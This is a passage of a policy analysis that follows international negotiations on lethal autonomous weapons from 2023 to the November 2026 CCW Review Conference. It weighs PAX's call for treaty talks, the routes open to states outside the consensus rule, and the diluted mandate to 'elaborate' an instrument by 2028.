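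Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* (2023) gives the example of a May 2023 meeting. The vast majority of states began by calling for prohibitions and regulations, but all of them eventually accepted a position offered by what the coalition called the most regressive states in the room. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* (2025), some states have also prevented debate at CCW meetings through procedural objections, such as refusing to confirm the rules of procedure. In 2025 the parties struggled to find anyone willing to chair their annual meeting, and cut it from three days to about half an hour.

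In its May 2024 reply to the Secretary-General, which the United Nations published, PAX wanted negotiations to start that year and finish as soon as possible, in whichever forum was most likely to be "ambitious and successful". It wrote that this "currently" seemed to be the General Assembly. It also thought talks in other forums should continue, because the forums can reinforce one another.

PAX's preference for New York therefore depended on circumstances, and it was not telling states to abandon Geneva. The timetable was hardly realistic. Because the Assembly usually votes in December, states could have agreed by the end of 2024 to negotiate, but they could not have started negotiating by then. When PAX repeated its call for negotiations in September 2025, it named neither a forum nor a date.

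### The regional conferences and Vienna

PAX wrote its reply just after a series of conferences at which governments could take positions without the consent of every CCW party. Costa Rica hosted the first in February 2023. More than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states backed its outcome, the Belén Communiqué, which called for urgent negotiations on a treaty with both prohibitions and regulations. The Caribbean Community also called for a treaty in a declaration from Trinidad and Tobago that September, as did the West African bloc ECOWAS in the Freetown Communiqué of April 2024.

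Luxembourg held a conference in April 2023, and the Philippines brought Indo-Pacific states together in Manila that December. Both meetings were mainly for discussion, and neither produced a joint call for a treaty. This is probably because Europe and the Indo-Pacific include many more states that are developing these weapons, or that fear a neighbour that is, than the three regions that did agree, which had less to give up.

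Austria then invited all states to Vienna on 29 and 30 April 2024, and 144 attended, more than belong to the CCW. PAX helped stage a civil society forum in the city at the same time. The conference ended with a summary by the Austrian chair, who affirmed a commitment to work urgently for an international legal instrument. States did not negotiate the summary, so attending did not commit them to it.

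The conferences gave states outside the CCW a say and showed that whole regions could agree on the aim of a treaty. They probably also made the General Assembly look more promising in May 2024 than it turned out to be that autumn, when states with more at stake joined the negotiations.

### Routes to a treaty

States could negotiate a new protocol to the CCW, which the ICRC asked for before the 2026 Review Conference. The convention already has a protocol banning blinding lasers, which the United States, Russia and China have all joined. But few armies relied on blinding lasers when states banned them in 1995, whereas autonomous weapons are already in use.

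The General Assembly could instead convene a conference that can decide by majority vote. The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, shows how much majority voting can matter. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text at a UN conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. The United States voted for it and signed it but never ratified it, and Russia has not joined.

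Willing states could also negotiate outside the UN. Canada started such a process on landmines in October 1996, after the CCW's parties had agreed only to restrict them, and states signed a ban in December 1997. Norway did the same for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, after the CCW's 2006 Review Conference failed to agree on negotiations. States adopted the resulting treaty in May 2008. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, argued for an external process on autonomous weapons after eight years of Geneva talks.

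In August 2026, the Stop Killer Robots coalition's *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) advised states on what to do if consensus failed again. It recommended first seeking a mandate for a CCW protocol at the November conference and allowing one year for the negotiations. If that failed, states could use Article 8 of the convention, under which a state or group of states sends the Secretary-General a written proposal for a protocol and he asks all the parties for their views. If a majority agrees (at least 65 of the 128 parties), he convenes a negotiating conference open to every state.

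This would remove the veto over starting negotiations, and support looked sufficient. By early September, 70 parties had expressed support for moving to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch. Some of them might still hesitate to force a conference on the United States and Russia.

Under Article 8, such a conference adopts protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", and countries adopted the convention by consensus in 1980. Opponents could therefore attend the conference and claim a veto over the final text. Supporters would have to dispute that reading or take the finished text elsewhere, as supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did.

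The coalition also said in its paper that the exact route or forum mattered less than starting. That is broadly consistent with PAX's 2024 advice, but the coalition now put Geneva first and treated New York as a place to voice support.

### Whether to leave the CCW

Those who want to keep the talks in the CCW argue that rules on autonomous weapons will achieve little unless the states that build the weapons take part. The Dutch cabinet gave this reason in 2022. If Russia and the United States stay outside a treaty, its members may give up weapons that their likely opponents keep. A NATO member might also find it hard to fight alongside American forces that use weapons it has banned.

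But staying in the CCW does not guarantee that these powers will accept rules. Russia could spend years weakening a protocol and then refuse to ratify it, leaving the other states with a worse treaty that still does not bind Russia. The case for staying therefore depends on how likely the military powers are to eventually agree to something useful.

Treaties can have some effect on states that never join them. The United States has not joined the cluster munitions ban, but in 2016 Textron, the last US manufacturer of these weapons, said it would stop making them, citing falling orders and the political climate. A treaty on autonomous weapons might put similar pressure on the arms and technology companies that PAX has studied.

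This influence has limits. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and approved landmines for it in 2024. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia. Stigma may also work less well against autonomous weapons. An unexploded bomblet is evidence that someone used a cluster munition, but a drone's wreckage may not show whether a person or the software chose the target.

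On balance, the argument for leaving the Geneva talks gets stronger each time they fail, because each failure makes the military powers less likely ever to accept binding rules there. But a treaty without those powers would mostly restrain states already willing to restrain themselves, at least in its early years. PAX accepted that risk when it asked the Dutch government in 2021 to look beyond the CCW if necessary.

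### The September 2026 text

The Group of Governmental Experts finished its three years of work in the early hours of 5 September 2026, after its Dutch chair proposed stopping the clock to extend the last day. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports the Dutch foreign minister's announcement that all 128 parties agreed to the text.

The text describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, something states had failed to agree on for more than a decade. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the chair explained that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A weapon fits the description if its users give it a category of targets, such as tanks, and it selects the individual targets itself. The chair distinguished this from an attack on a "specific group of targets" that the users have identified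 themselves, such as a particular formation.

That distinction could exclude weapons that PAX's definition covers. If a commander sends a munition against one column of tanks and the munition chooses which tank to hit, PAX's definition applies because nobody approves the individual attack, but the Geneva description might not.

The text also affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts systems that cannot comply. The final version dropped references to ethical considerations and to the design and development of weapons, and it covered only international humanitarian law instead of all international law. Human Rights Watch blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for much of what was missing. The omission of ethical considerations matters a great deal to PAX, whose main objection to the weapons is ethical.

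Human Rights Watch still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. Türkiye joined the consensus, but its delegate said that the group's work should not serve as a step towards a legally binding instrument and that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standards.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure led to the cancellation of some formal meetings, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (Reuters, 2026).

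Supporters of a treaty disagreed about how quickly to negotiate it. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states also supported a one-year deadline, as the coalition had recommended. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises reporting by the *Guardian*, lists Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as the leaders of that push.

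The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. According to Løvold, the United States and Russia gradually weakened the text during the week, and Russia objected even to the word "negotiate". Delegates said in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes how the proposal shrank. By Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. Someone had suggested "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" instead of "protocol". On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", which hardly anyone present seemed to understand.

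During the night the pro-treaty majority gave up one legal commitment after another. The framework protocol became a protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then one with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still had states negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both that phrase and the word "negotiate". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

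The parties finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and gave themselves two years, but left open whether it would be legally binding. The 2023 mandate had required the experts' group to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). Moving from the elements to the instrument itself is progress, but any party can still veto the result, and a political declaration might fulfil the task.

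The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, told Reuters that the deal was a significant achievement and showed that diplomacy could still produce results in a divided world. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws said it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". Nicole van Rooijen, speaking for the coalition, said that delaying a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk". PAX does not appear to have published a reaction in its own name, so it is unclear whether it shares Løvold's conclusion that states must now look for a treaty elsewhere.

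### PAX's diagnosis and timetable against the record

The November conference supports much of PAX's diagnosis. Reuters reports that around 100 countries backed binding rules, but the final text reflects the position of the few that opposed them. Løvold's account suggests that the need for consensus weakened the text even before anyone formally blocked it, because the majority kept making concessions to win over Russia and the United States.

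PAX's phrase "a small minority" is accurate as a count of states, but it understates the problem, because the minority includes the two states with the largest nuclear arsenals and some of the biggest arms producers. Many governments want these states in a treaty and would still want them there without the consensus rule. The rule explains why Geneva has produced no treaty, but not why the majority has been reluctant to negotiate elsewhere. The General Assembly has not opened negotiations either, and the British statement of 2025 showed that even some governments that vote for its resolutions want to keep any negotiations in Geneva.

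PAX also suggested that talks in different forums could reinforce one another. Some evidence supports this, since the Assembly urged the Geneva group to complete its work and the group agreed on a text in 2026. But the group's mandate already ran to 2026, so it might have finished without the Assembly's urging. Opponents of a treaty could also cite the unfinished work in Geneva as a reason not to start anything in New York.

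States have missed PAX's timetable by at least two years. PAX wanted negotiations to begin in 2024, but by the end of November 2026 states had agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. If that instrument is not binding, treaty negotiations will still not have begun four years after PAX wanted them to start.
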